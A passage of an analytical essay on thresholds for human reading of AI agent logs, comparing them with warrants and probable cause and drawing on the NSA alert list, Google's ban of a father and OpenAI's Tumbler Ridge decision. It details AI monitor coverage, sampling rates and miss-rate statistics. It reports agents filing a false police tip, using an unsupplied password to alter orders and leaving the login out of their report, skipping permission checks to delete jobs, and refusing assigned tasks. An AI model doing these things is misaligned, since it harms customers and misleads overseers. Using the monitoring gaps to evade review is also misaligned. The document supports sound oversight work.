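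A list will also miss conduct that its writers didn't foresee. According to O'Keefe and Winter, Anthropic's agents submitted a false tip to a real police department in one of this year's incidents, which few people would have thought to list. A reviewer using judgment would probably have seen the problem immediately, but a reviewer can also say "it looked suspicious" to hide curiosity about a customer's business or a grudge against an engineer.

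If a provider listed dozens of trivial warning signs, a reviewer could find a pretext to open almost any busy agent's log. Traffic law creates a similar problem. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held that police may stop a driver for a traffic violation even if their real aim is to look for drugs, and nearly every driver breaks some traffic rule eventually.

A middle course would combine a short list of serious conduct with a written exception for conduct not on the list. To open a log under the exception, the reviewer would describe the conduct, explain why it is as serious as the listed items, and get approval from someone more senior than the usual approver. The company would then have a month to add the conduct to the list, after which nobody could use the exception for that conduct again. Anthropic's closed set of reason codes for staff access is a partial precedent.

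The company should also publish how often it uses exceptions. If a third of all readings needed one, the list would no longer restrict reviewers much.

### Opening the log in stages

A valid warning sign justifies reading enough of the log to find out whether the suspicion is right, which is often much less than all of it. The reviewer could start with the least revealing information and read more only if they still can't tell.

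| Stage | What the reviewer sees of the shop's log | What it can help settle |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Times, tools used, whether the agent is still running, earlier flags | Whether the case is urgent or part of a pattern |
| Redacted summary | Software's account of the suspicious steps, without names or contact details | Whether the flag describes a plausible violation |
| Excerpt | The engineer's instructions and the agent's commands around step 31 | What the agent did, and whether the engineer asked for it |
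| Full log | Everything, including the shopper's address and the colleague's email | Where the agent got its information, and how far any damage spread |

The early stages can still expose private information. A file name such as "leave-for-operation" would reveal the colleague's news in the metadata, and a summary without her name might still identify her to someone who knows the team. The summary can also be wrong, so it should never be the only basis for penalising a customer.

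The excerpt could be limited to the user's messages and the agent's actions, which are all that Anthropic's classifier receives. The classifier did worse on the test of overeager behaviour when Anthropic also gave it the agent's messages and the results of the agent's actions. When given only the actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

Anthropic left out the results mainly to protect the classifier from prompt injection, but doing so would also protect privacy. The shopper's address and the colleague's email entered the shop's log as results when the agent opened a file and a message. An excerpt with only instructions and commands would omit most of this information but still show the login. Some personal details would remain, because an agent can repeat a name in a command. The reviewer couldn't always tell where the agent had found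 something, and might then have a good reason to ask for the results of a particular step.

### A procedure based on the warrant

The procedure below combines safeguards adapted from warrants with extensions of rules that some AI companies already have. None of the companies' published policies includes all of these steps. The time limits are only examples.

1. Before opening anything, the reviewer writes down the ground. This includes the trigger, the steps that show it, the monitor's record on similar flags, and any check that cleared the agent.
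2. An approver from outside the reviewer's team decides whether the ground meets the standard and records why.
3. The approval names the log and a range of steps or times. For a pattern, it lists each log.
4. The provider asks the customer for an explanation before anyone reads the contents, unless the question could warn a suspect or cause a dangerous delay.
5. The reviewer opens the log in stages and stops once the question has an answer. Opening the full log requires a second approval.
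6. The approval expires after three days. American federal search warrants also expire, after 14 days at most.
7. Software records who viewed which steps and when, in a form that the reviewer can't alter.
8. The customer receives a notice that gives the trigger and the steps that the reviewer saw. The provider may delay it for up to 90 days if an earlier notice could warn a suspect.
9. In an emergency, a reviewer may open the log without approval, but someone uninvolved must examine the decision by the next day.

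The approver is probably the weakest part. Microsoft already requires a manager's approval, but a manager who sees dozens of requests a day may stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one routine permission request was replaced by a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while Anthropic's software caught 89%.

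The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. But Anthropic also found that users approve 93% of ordinary permission requests. A provider could similarly test its approvers by occasionally sending them a request with inadequate grounds and recording whether they refuse it. It could also limit requests so that approvers have time to read each one properly.

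The emergency route needs a narrow definition, or reviewers will use it whenever approval is slow. It should cover only serious harm that would probably happen before an approver could answer. Software can often pause a running agent, so emergencies should be rare. One might arise if the shop's agent had already sent customer records to a public website and the reviewer needed the site's address to get them taken down.

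The notice should also be more specific than Anthropic's record of staff access, which doesn't state the evidence. If the notice included the trigger and the steps, the shop could judge whether the reading was reasonable and complain if it wasn't.

### Unrelated discoveries

A reviewer may come across something unrelated to the trigger. American police can generally use evidence in plain view during a lawful search, but they can't use it as an excuse to search further. In *Arizona v. Hicks* (1987), police entered an apartment after someone fired a shot through its floor. An officer noticed expensive stereo equipment, suspected it was stolen, and moved some of it to read the serial numbers. The Supreme Court held that moving the equipment was a separate search, which needed its own probable cause.

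*United States v. Carey* (1999) applied a similar limit to computers. A detective with a warrant to look for evidence of drug dealing opened an image file that showed child sexual abuse, then opened many more. The appeals court held that he exceeded the warrant by continuing to look for such images.

A provider should probably be stricter than the police, because an agent's log can reveal far more of a person's life than a room does. Reviewers would ignore unrelated matters and would not copy them or mention them to colleagues. For example, if the excerpt showed that the engineer was applying for another job, the provider should not tell anyone at the shop.

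Three exceptions seem justified. A reviewer could act on an immediate danger to someone's life and would have to report anything the law requires. If the excerpt contained signs of another serious violation on the list, the reviewer would stop and ask for a new approval. Minor violations wouldn't qualify, because reviewers could otherwise use a serious warning sign as an excuse to look for them.

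### When a reading was unjustified

Whether a reviewer was justified in reading a log should depend on what they knew when they opened it. If they had enough evidence to meet the standard, the reading was justified even if the log showed no violation. Finding a violation doesn't excuse a reading that began without enough evidence.

A provider could adopt a version of the courts' rule on illegally obtained evidence and refuse to suspend or penalise a customer over anything it learned from reading logs without justification. It should still stop any harm in progress. If it learned that a thief was using the shop's password, ignoring the theft would only hurt the shop and its customers.

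The penalty for staff who read a log improperly should depend on why they did it. Someone who misunderstood the standard may need training, while someone who opened a log out of curiosity should lose access and perhaps their job. The approver should share responsibility, because otherwise the easiest way to do the job would be to approve everything. In either case, the provider should tell the customer, who would otherwise have no reason to question the reading.

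### One password file, two explanations

Suppose the shop's agent opens the settings file at step 12, and the monitor detects that the file contains the password to the live database. This alone wouldn't be a trigger, because the agent could reasonably read the settings to find out why an import fails. Anthropic's system lets agents read files without a classifier check.

At step 31, the agent logs in to the database with that password. The list includes using a credential that the task did not supply, so the monitor flags the log. It quotes the command, and a separate program confirms that the command appears in the log. Reviewers have confirmed 30 of the monitor's last 200 flags of this kind, or 15%, and the company requires at least 5% for harm on this scale. The reviewer records all of this, and the approver allows the reviewer to read steps 28 to 34 if the earlier stages don't settle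 the matter.

The metadata shows that the session has ended and the account has no earlier flags, so the provider has time to ask the shop about the login. It contacts the shop's security manager instead of the engineer, because the engineer is a possible suspect and an intruder might be using the engineer's account.

In the innocent version, the security manager replies that the head of the database team approved the login by phone that morning. The reviewer closes the case without reading any of the log's contents. The company records a false alarm, which lowers the monitor's record to 30 out of 201, and tells the shop in its notice that staff saw only metadata. Asking was more useful than reading the full log would have been, because the phone call isn't in the log. The security manager could be mistaken or lying, so the provider might want further proof if the possible harm were much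 greater.

In the other version, the security manager replies that nobody approved the login. The probability of a violation is now much higher than 15%, so the reviewer moves on to the redacted summary. According to the summary, the agent changed some orders in the live database and left the login out of its final report. The reviewer opens the excerpt to check this and finds that the engineer had asked only why the import was failing and that the agent's commands altered 212 orders.

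The agent's reasoning at step 30 describes the login as the quickest way to get the import working. This suggests that the agent was overeager, but the reviewer can't be sure and doesn't need to be. The provider tells the shop which orders the agent changed, and the shop restores them and replaces the password.

The agent opened the email about the colleague's operation at step 19, outside the approved range, so the reviewer never saw it. If the excerpt had shown the agent copying orders to an outside address, the reviewer could have asked for a second approval to find out what else the agent had sent. Even then, the approver could have let the reviewer read the commands that sent data out but not the mailbox.

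## What happened when thresholds were ignored, too low or too high?

A threshold protects people only if it is sensible and staff follow it. The US National Security Agency (NSA) ignored its threshold for searching phone records. Google closed a father's account on weak evidence and kept it closed after the police cleared him. OpenAI read a future killer's chats and decided they didn't justify telling the police.

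These cases involve phone records, photographs and chatbot conversations rather than agent logs. But in each one, software picked a few people out of a mass of private data, and an organisation then had to decide what its staff could look at and how to respond. A provider faces the same decisions when a monitor flags an agent log.

### The NSA's alert list

In May 2006, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, allowed the NSA to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The records showed which numbers had called each other, but not what anyone said. Almost all of them belonged to people nobody suspected of anything, so the court allowed the NSA to search them only when facts gave rise to a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that a phone number was linked to terrorism. This standard is close to the one in *Terry*.

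The NSA already had an "alert list" of phone numbers that interested its counterterrorism analysts. Every day, software compared the list with newly arrived phone records and notified analysts of any match. According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009), only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers (about 11%) on the list in January 2009 had met the standard. The NSA allowed further analysis only of approved numbers, but the automated comparison itself had broken the court's rules every day since 2006.

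The NSA said some of its staff thought the condition covered only "archived data", meaning records already stored in certain databases. The judge replied that this reading "strains credulity", because it would let the NSA avoid the rule by choosing where to store the records.

AI companies openly let software scan everything and restrict only what people read, but they still need to decide which automated searches staff may run. An employee who can't open the online shop's log might still ask a program which customers' logs mention a particular person or a rival company. The answer could reveal a lot, so a search like that should need a reason too.

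The NSA also misinformed the court for more than two years. In August 2006, it reported that all the foreign numbers on the list had met the standard, and it repeated much the same description in every later report. The lawyer who drafted the first report had asked colleagues to make sure everything in it was "absolutely true", but nobody corrected it. The NSA later said that no single person had fully understood how the system worked. The mistake came to light after Justice Department officials attended a briefing at the agency on 9 January 2009, according to the U.S. government's *Memorandum of US* (2009). The public learned of it later from declassified documents and news reports such as the Los Angeles Times' *NSA admits wrongly adding 16,000 phone numbers to 'alert list'* (2013).

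Some analysts broke the rule because they didn't realise they were searching the protected records. Over five days in April 2008, 31 of them searched using 2,373 foreign numbers that nobody had checked against the standard. The NSA suspended their access until they had more training, and changed its software so that analysts had to acknowledge when they were entering those records. Two analysts still searched with another 280 unchecked numbers that winter.

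In March 2009, the court let the NSA keep collecting records but stopped trusting it to apply the threshold. The NSA had to ask the court's permission before each intelligence search, giving the phone number and the facts behind its suspicion. If someone's life was in immediate danger, it could search first and notify the court by 5 p.m. on the next business day. The NSA had also installed a technical block on searches with unapproved numbers, but the judge did not accept this as proof that the problem was solved. In 2015, Congress voted to end the bulk collection.

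The NSA first tried training and an on-screen acknowledgement, and neither was enough. A provider could instead use a log store that opens a file only after an approval is recorded, which would be harder to bypass by accident. Somebody outside the team should also compare the approvals with the files staff opened, because a company can misdescribe its own system in good faith.

### A father's medical photographs

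In February 2021, a father in San Francisco noticed that his toddler's penis was swollen and took photographs to track the problem. A nurse asked the family to send pictures for a doctor to review before a video appointment. Kashmir Hill reported the story in the *New York Times* article *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022), identifying the father only as Mark.

Google's software flagged the photographs as harmful, and the company disabled Mark's account. He lost his contacts, emails, photographs and phone plan, according to The Daily Beast's *Google Brought Cops Down on Dad Who Took Medical Pics*. The San Francisco police investigated him and served search warrants on Google and his internet provider. An investigator asked for his searches, location history, messages and every file he had stored with Google, according to a summary in Max Frequency's *A dad took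 photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022).

According to EFF, an American digital rights group, people at Google viewed Mark's entire collection of family photographs as well as the flagged one. The police concluded that there had been "no crime committed", and Mark sent Google the document that showed this, but Google still refused to reopen the account. According to Hill's article, as quoted in Hasnain's *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor*, police in Houston cleared another father, and a Google spokeswoman said that the company stood by its decisions in both cases.

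These were new photographs, so the software could not have matched them by hash to images from an earlier case and had to classify them by what they showed. Human review should help most with this kind of flag, but the pictures were innocent because the nurse had asked for them, which a reviewer could not see in the pictures themselves. Looking through hundreds of family photographs didn't reveal her request, but asking the father might have. At the shop, the equivalent fact was a manager's approval by phone.

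Child abuse is so serious that one alarming photograph was probably enough reason for a trained reviewer to look at it. It was a much weaker reason to look through the rest of the collection and permanently close the account. Google is free to refuse a customer on evidence that wouldn't support a criminal charge, as EFF acknowledges. But once the police had explained the photographs, Google needed another reason to keep the account closed, and it should have told Mark what it was.

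Agents could make this kind of mistake more harmful. If the shop got its coding agent, email and file storage from one company, it could lose access to all three because of a mistaken flag on the agent's log. A provider could limit the damage by suspending only the agent while it investigates, and by letting customers retrieve their files even after a ban.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

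OpenAI had banned one of her ChatGPT accounts eight months earlier. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote that an automated system detected the account in June 2025 and sent it to human review. The reviewers had to decide whether the account broke OpenAI's usage policy and whether to refer it to the police. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) reports that about a dozen employees looked at the posts, which described scenarios involving gun violence.

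OpenAI's test for referring a user to the police was whether the case involved "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect* (2026). The company said it found no credible or imminent planning, so it banned the account without telling the police. Under a test like this, a user could write about violence repeatedly in disturbing detail without being reported, as long as nothing suggested an attack was close.

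How OpenAI reached the decision is in dispute. Some employees wanted to contact the police, but the company's leaders decided against it, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a critical account by the law firm Edelson based on *Wall Street Journal* reporting. British Columbia's lawsuit also alleges that leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. No court has ruled on the allegation.

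After the ban, she opened a second ChatGPT account, and OpenAI's system for detecting banned users who return did not catch it. The company found the account only after her name became public. The ban may have left OpenAI knowing less about her, because nobody connected what she wrote on the second account with what reviewers had seen on the first.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since loosened its criteria with advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. Staff can now refer someone who hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and would refer the June 2025 account if they discovered it today. OpenAI promised to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police, get better at detecting banned users who return, and periodically reassess the thresholds in its automated systems.

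OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published two months later, still uses the phrase "imminent and credible risk". The company therefore kept much the same wording but changed how much evidence satisfies it. Users who read only the published test would have had little idea that the threshold had changed.

O'Leary dated the work on the criteria to "several months ago", so it apparently began before the attack. OpenAI could then have applied the looser test to accounts it had recently banned for violent content, though the letter doesn't mention any such check. A provider that lowers a threshold should recheck earlier cases that fell just short of the old one, as far as its data-deletion rules allow.

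### Lawsuits and a Canadian bill

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. Survivors, victims' families and the province are suing in California. In early September, witnesses to the shooting announced 30 more lawsuits, which British Columbia's premier blamed on OpenAI's decision to walk away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

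OpenAI has asked the courts to dismiss the suits. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) quotes the company's argument that it has no "special duty to warn" like that of a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. California's highest court recognised that duty for therapists in the 1970s. The comparison is imperfect because a therapist knows a patient far better than a chatbot company knows a user, but OpenAI's staff had read the conversations and considered a referral.

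On 3 December, a federal judge ordered the release of the attacker's chat logs, with narrow redactions for material such as advice on weapons. OpenAI had cited the Stored Communications Act, the main federal limit on disclosing stored messages, but the judge found the company had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT. If other courts agree, the act may not protect many agent logs either. A company's rules on staff access also can't guarantee that a stored log stays private once it becomes evidence in a lawsuit.

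The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, in June. According to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026), a chatbot service would have to interrupt a user who expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and direct them to a crisis service staffed by people. Companies would also have to publish safety plans with figures on flagged content. The bill mainly makes companies disclose their policies and doesn't require them to report threats to the police. It was still before Parliament in October, when the government tabled Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), an assessment of the bill's effects on constitutional rights.

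A duty to report might not have changed OpenAI's decision. Emily Laidlaw, a cybersecurity law expert at the University of Calgary, told the Canadian radio station 620 CKRM that a legal minimum would probably not differ much from the policy OpenAI said it already had. She also said in The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026) that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable".

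### The threshold for telling the police

OpenAI's threshold for reading the attacker's first account worked, since software flagged the conversations and people read them. A looser rule on reading would have made no difference to that account, because the dispute is about what the staff should have done next. A provider needs separate thresholds for reading conversations and for acting on them, because mistakes in each have different consequences.

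| Decision | If the provider acts wrongly | If it wrongly does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Read part of a log | A stranger learns something private | A violation goes unnoticed |
| Suspend an account | The user loses work or access to files | The misuse continues |
| Tell the customer about an employee's conduct | An innocent employee comes under suspicion | The customer can't repair the damage |
| Tell the police | An innocent person faces an investigation | Somebody may be hurt |

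Telling the police should usually require more evidence than reading does. In Mark's case, a report led the investigator to ask for everything in his Google account. Reviewers also know more after reading, so a company can read on fairly weak evidence and still refuse to report most of what it reads. If it used the same threshold for both, it would either read too little or report too much.

The severity of the possible harm also matters here, and asking whether harm is *imminent* doesn't measure it. Imminence is a sensible reason to skip the usual approval in an emergency, but a credible plan for an attack next year is also worth reporting, and the police would have more time to act on it.

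In 2025, OpenAI said that it did not refer cases of self-harm to the police because of "the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions" (Apostol, 2025, *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed 'Dangerous'*). People who expect a visit from the police may stop describing their worst thoughts to a chatbot, which might otherwise have pointed them towards help. The same worry applies, less strongly, to people who write about hurting others but would never do it.

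A company also has options between banning a user and calling the police. OpenAI notifies parents who have linked their account to their teenager's if its system and reviewers detect signs of acute distress. In April it said that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact. Both features work only if someone has set them up beforehand.

When a provider finds a problem in an agent's log, it should usually tell its customer first. If the shop's agent had sent shoppers' records to an outside address, the shop would need to know quickly and could decide whether to call the police. The provider would have to consider going to the police directly if the shop seemed to be running a fraud, or if the log contained signs that someone was about to be hurt.

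### Hindsight

The reviewers had to judge the June 2025 conversations before the shooting made them look like an obvious warning, and to compare them with those of other users who wrote about guns and killing, including novelists and people upset by the news. If 1,000 accounts looked equally alarming and only one user went on to attack anyone, a rule that required reporting her to the police would also have required reporting 999 others. O'Leary's letter doesn't include the real number, and without it an outsider can't judge whether the old threshold was reasonable.

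If employees did recommend calling the police in June 2025, their judgment is evidence against OpenAI that doesn't depend on hindsight. OpenAI's statement that it would refer the account today is weaker evidence, because the company made it after learning what happened.

A fairer test would be to remove the identifying details from the June 2025 file, mix it with similar files from users who harmed nobody, and give them all to trained reviewers who don't know the outcomes. The results would show whether reviewers using the looser criteria flag this case, and how many harmless users they also flag. Even then, nobody could be certain that a referral would have prevented the attack.

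OpenAI has also said that ChatGPT refused the attacker's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny. The company cites these figures in the chatbot's defence. But software can count refusals, and 1,800 seems like enough to justify a closer look. The strength of that signal depends on how many refusals came before the ban and how many other users have similar totals. The same is true for an agent that keeps attempting actions its safeguards block.

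Hindsight also makes the flag in Mark's case seem absurd, because the reader knows about the nurse. The first reviewer deserves some sympathy, having seen a picture of a child's genitals with no explanation. Google's later refusal is harder to excuse, because by then the company had the explanation and the result of the police investigation.

### What appeals can measure

Companies publish little about how often they punish the wrong person, but Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives figures for the second half of 2025.

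| Anthropic, July to December 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,700 |

Anthropic overturned about 3.3% of the appealed bans, or roughly one in 850 of all bans. These rates are approximate because some appeals may concern bans from an earlier period. OpenAI also lets people appeal and says it reviews those appeals, but its April statement on community safety gives no figures.

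The Anthropic figures don't establish an error rate of one in 850, because most banned users never appealed. Many of them probably knew they had broken the rules, but others may have opened a new account, switched to a competitor or not known that they could appeal. If the bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 47,000 bans would have been mistaken, rather than 1,700. The true number could well be lower than 47,000, because wrongly banned users are presumably more likely to appeal.

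It could also be higher, because an appeal can repeat the original mistake. If Google had published similar statistics, Mark's case would have counted as a ban upheld on review. But some reversals may have been lenient decisions about people who did break a rule, and these would make the company look less accurate than it was.

The totals also combine very different decisions. Anthropic can ban an account for being in a country it doesn't serve, and such a ban isn't evidence of whether its monitors interpret conversations correctly. The figures don't separate those bans from ones based on content, or show how many bans a person checked first. The most useful breakdown for a rule about reading logs would be by type of flag, with a separate count of the cases that somebody read before the ban.

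Appeals don't measure the violations a company missed, because people appeal only when they have been penalized. These figures would not include the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account, or any reading of a log that led to no penalty. If a reviewer opened the shop's log because of a false alarm and then closed it without acting, the engineer would have no ban to appeal, and the colleague whose email was in the log would have no account with the provider.

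## How many logs do people read, and should some be read without suspicion?

To learn what a monitor misses, a company has to check some of the logs the monitor didn't flag, because reviews of flagged logs and appeals can't reveal violations the company never noticed. How much it can realistically check depends on how many logs people read now. The best public figures are for the agents that OpenAI and Anthropic run for their own work.

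### About 50 logs a week

By March 2026, OpenAI's monitor had checked internal coding logs for five months and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, according to IT Brief UK. The alerts went to safety and security staff, and many came from deliberate tests of the system. No real conversation set off the highest alert level, which OpenAI reserves for rarer and more serious misbehaviour such as coherent scheming.

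Anthropic hasn't published how many logs its most-used internal platform produces, but Pistillo and colleagues estimate 50 to 100 million a week. They base this on the platform's 100,000 weekly flags and its flag rate of one to two logs in every thousand. People read about 50 of the platform's logs each week, or one in every one to two million.

| | OpenAI's internal coding agents | Anthropic's most-used internal platform |
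|---|---|---|
| Logs | Tens of millions in five months | 50 to 100 million a week (estimated) |
| Flags or alerts | About 1,000 moderate alerts | About 100,000 a week |
| Sent to people | About 1,000, or 46 a week | About 50 a week |
| Share of logs sent to people | 0.001% to 0.01% | 0.00005% to 0.0001% |

These percentages are rough. Pistillo and colleagues took the number of readings from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) and the flag rate from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and the two documents may not cover exactly the same systems or weeks. The companies may also count logs differently. If one gives each helper agent its own log and the other keeps a whole session in one log, the same work would produce very different totals.

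The figures also cover only reviews by safety and security staff. Engineers see much of what their own agents produce, though they can't read all of it either. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026) that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

Outsiders have done little to verify Anthropic's numbers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the misalignment section of the risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review "relatively lightweight" and say they based it solely on the company's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions.

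### Logs that even the software skips

A low rate of human reading would matter less if software had checked every log. In March, OpenAI said it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. In October, METR estimated that only about 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). Both estimates can be true, because the first covers coding agents and the second covers all agents that use models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5. But a reader who knew only the first would probably have thought the coverage was nearly complete.

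Anthropic samples much of its internal traffic. The ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), which covers the report's security content, lists the rates.

| Internal traffic at Anthropic | Share that a monitor checks |
|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from common agent software | All |
| Other output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% |
| Tool calls with a large potential effect, from common coding agents | 25% |
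| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

Sampling limits what even an excellent monitor can catch. A monitor that detects 90% of the violations it checks, but checks only 25% of tool calls, will catch about 23% of single-call violations. Misbehaviour that spans more calls is easier to catch. If an agent makes ten harmful calls, a random 25% sample has a 94% chance of including at least one, but a 0.2% sample has only a 2% chance. Anthropic has extended its monitoring since the report, so some of these rates are probably out of date.

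Some work leaves no log to sample. In one incident that ai.rud.is describes, an Anthropic employee whose AI use wasn't logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start helpers that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Staff found out because of the deletions. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

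### Staffing as the real threshold

Neither company has published how strong the evidence must be before a person reads an internal log. If software ranks the flags and people read from the top until they run out of time, the threshold is the score of the last log they read. That threshold could be low in a quiet week, and so high in a week with a serious incident that logs with strong evidence go unread.

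The published numbers are consistent with this. OpenAI sent about as many logs a week to people as Anthropic did, although Anthropic's platform appears to produce at least ten times as many. Two companies are too few to rule out coincidence, especially since OpenAI's count includes many tests.

It is also possible that Anthropic's filter works well and only about 50 flags a week deserve a person's attention. Outsiders can't tell, and Anthropic may not know either. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission that it "did not run extensive evaluations of the recursive summarization and human review steps." The filter and the summaries remove 99.95% of the flags, so a mistake at those stages could hide far more than a mistake by a reader.

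The limit on how many logs people read is at least partly a decision about staffing. At ten minutes each, 50 logs a week would take one person a little over eight hours. Some logs surely take much longer, and the readers are researchers who presumably have other work, but a company of Anthropic's size could read several times as many if it chose to.

Anthropic's vetting of training environments, the simulated tasks in which its models learn, offers better evidence of overload. By spring 2026, the company was creating environments faster than its systems could vet them. A person had to judge each flagged environment, and Anthropic says problems began to outpace its ability to filter or fix them. Reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training too long. Anthropic doesn't blame haste for these mistakes, and adding staff would not have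 helped much if the reviewers were applying the wrong criteria. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

A company could set its threshold for reading logs without regard to how many reviewers it has, then count the logs that met the threshold but went unread. If that count grew, the company would have to hire more reviewers, improve the monitor or openly raise the threshold. Publishing this count would be more informative than publishing the number of flags, since most flags might be trivial.

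### Fifteen minutes, three minutes and two and a half hours

Pistillo and colleagues divide the response to misbehaviour into three delays: from the agent's action to the flag, from the flag to the review, and from the review to the fix. For the OpenAI agent that reached an outside chatbot, the flag came within 15 minutes of the action, the review three minutes after the flag, and the fix two and a half hours after the review.

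Almost 90% of the time passed after someone had started reading, and most of it went to understanding the problem, deciding what to do and stopping the run. If reviewers had been free to open any log without a flag or an approval, they could have saved only the three minutes between the flag and the review, unless one of them had happened to be watching.

Software can shorten that delay without giving anyone the right to read logs. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers who use its models, describes a monitor that can stop a conversation automatically. The guide warns that a flag means only that the agent's actions need review and does not prove that anyone broke a rule. A flag is enough evidence for a temporary stop, because the company can undo the stop if the flag turns out to be wrong.

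Anthropic's reviews usually happen within a week of the log, or within a few days when a model is new. That is soon enough to learn how a model tends to behave, but too late to interrupt most runs. According to a news story carried by Webull, the company's risk report describes another case in which Claude agents refused parts of an assigned task, and the people running them noticed only after a manual review three days later.

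Reading logs at random would be an even slower defence, since reviewers would reach any particular log only by chance. It would mainly help measure how well the monitor works.

### What reading only flagged logs leaves out

If reviewers read only flagged logs, they can measure the monitor's precision but not its miss rate, the share of real violations it never flags. A monitor that flagged only ten obvious violations and missed a thousand subtle ones would have perfect precision.

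The main objection to requiring cause before a person reads a log is that the rule relies on the monitor to find cause, yet prevents people from discovering that the monitor is bad at finding it. The Supreme Court noted the same problem with the field records of drug dogs.

Monitors miss some problems. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a technique in which Claude assesses the safety of a conversation straight after replying. Since June, the technique has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. Anthropic also didn't notice that its models had reached real systems during cybersecurity tests until a disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to search its records. In a commentary on the company's claims, *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi cites this failure to question whether Anthropic would notice serious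 misbehavior by its models.

Reading a random sample of unflagged logs would test the monitor directly. Suppose that reviewers read n of them and find no violations. Let q be the true share of unflagged logs that contain one. The chance of finding none is (1 − q)^n, which is close to e^(−qn) when q is small. The highest value of q that still leaves a 5% chance of finding none is therefore given by:

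e^(−qn) = 0.05, so qn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and q ≈ 3/n

If people read n randomly chosen unflagged logs and find no violations, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 3/n of all unflagged logs contain one. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Random unflagged logs read, with no violations found | Upper limit on the share with a violation | Hours at ten minutes each | Weeks at 50 logs a week |
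|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 50 | 6 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 500 | 60 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 5,000 | 600 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 50,000 | 6,000 |

Establishing a limit of 1 in 10,000 takes 5,000 hours of reading, or about two and a half years of full-time work for one person. At Anthropic's current pace, it would take more than 11 years, even if reviewers stopped reading flagged logs.

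When violations are rare, even that much reading gives a poor estimate of the miss rate. The monitor in the earlier example caught 90 violations and missed ten, which were among about 999,000 unflagged logs. If reviewers read 30,000 of those logs at random, they would have only about a 26% chance of finding any of the ten. If they found none, there could still be up to about 100 missed violations, by the rule of three. The monitor's true miss rate is 10%, but the reviewers couldn't rule out a rate above 50%.

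They would need to read about 259,000 logs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten. The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every violation they see. If they recognise only half, the upper limit doubles, and they may have no way of knowing that they missed the rest.

Reviewers can do better by sampling where violations would matter most. Suppose that in 100,000 of the unflagged logs, the agent had access to a live database. If reviewers sampled 3,000 of these and found no violations, they could estimate that the group contained at most about 100, with a tenth of the reading. They would learn nothing about the other 899,000 logs, so the company would have to be fairly sure it had chosen the right group.

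### The case for random inspection

Unlike every other method, random reading doesn't require anyone to know what to look for. A monitor searches for the violations listed in its instructions, and a planted test contains a violation that somebody thought of. A random log may contain something nobody imagined, such as the false tip that Anthropic's agents sent to the police.

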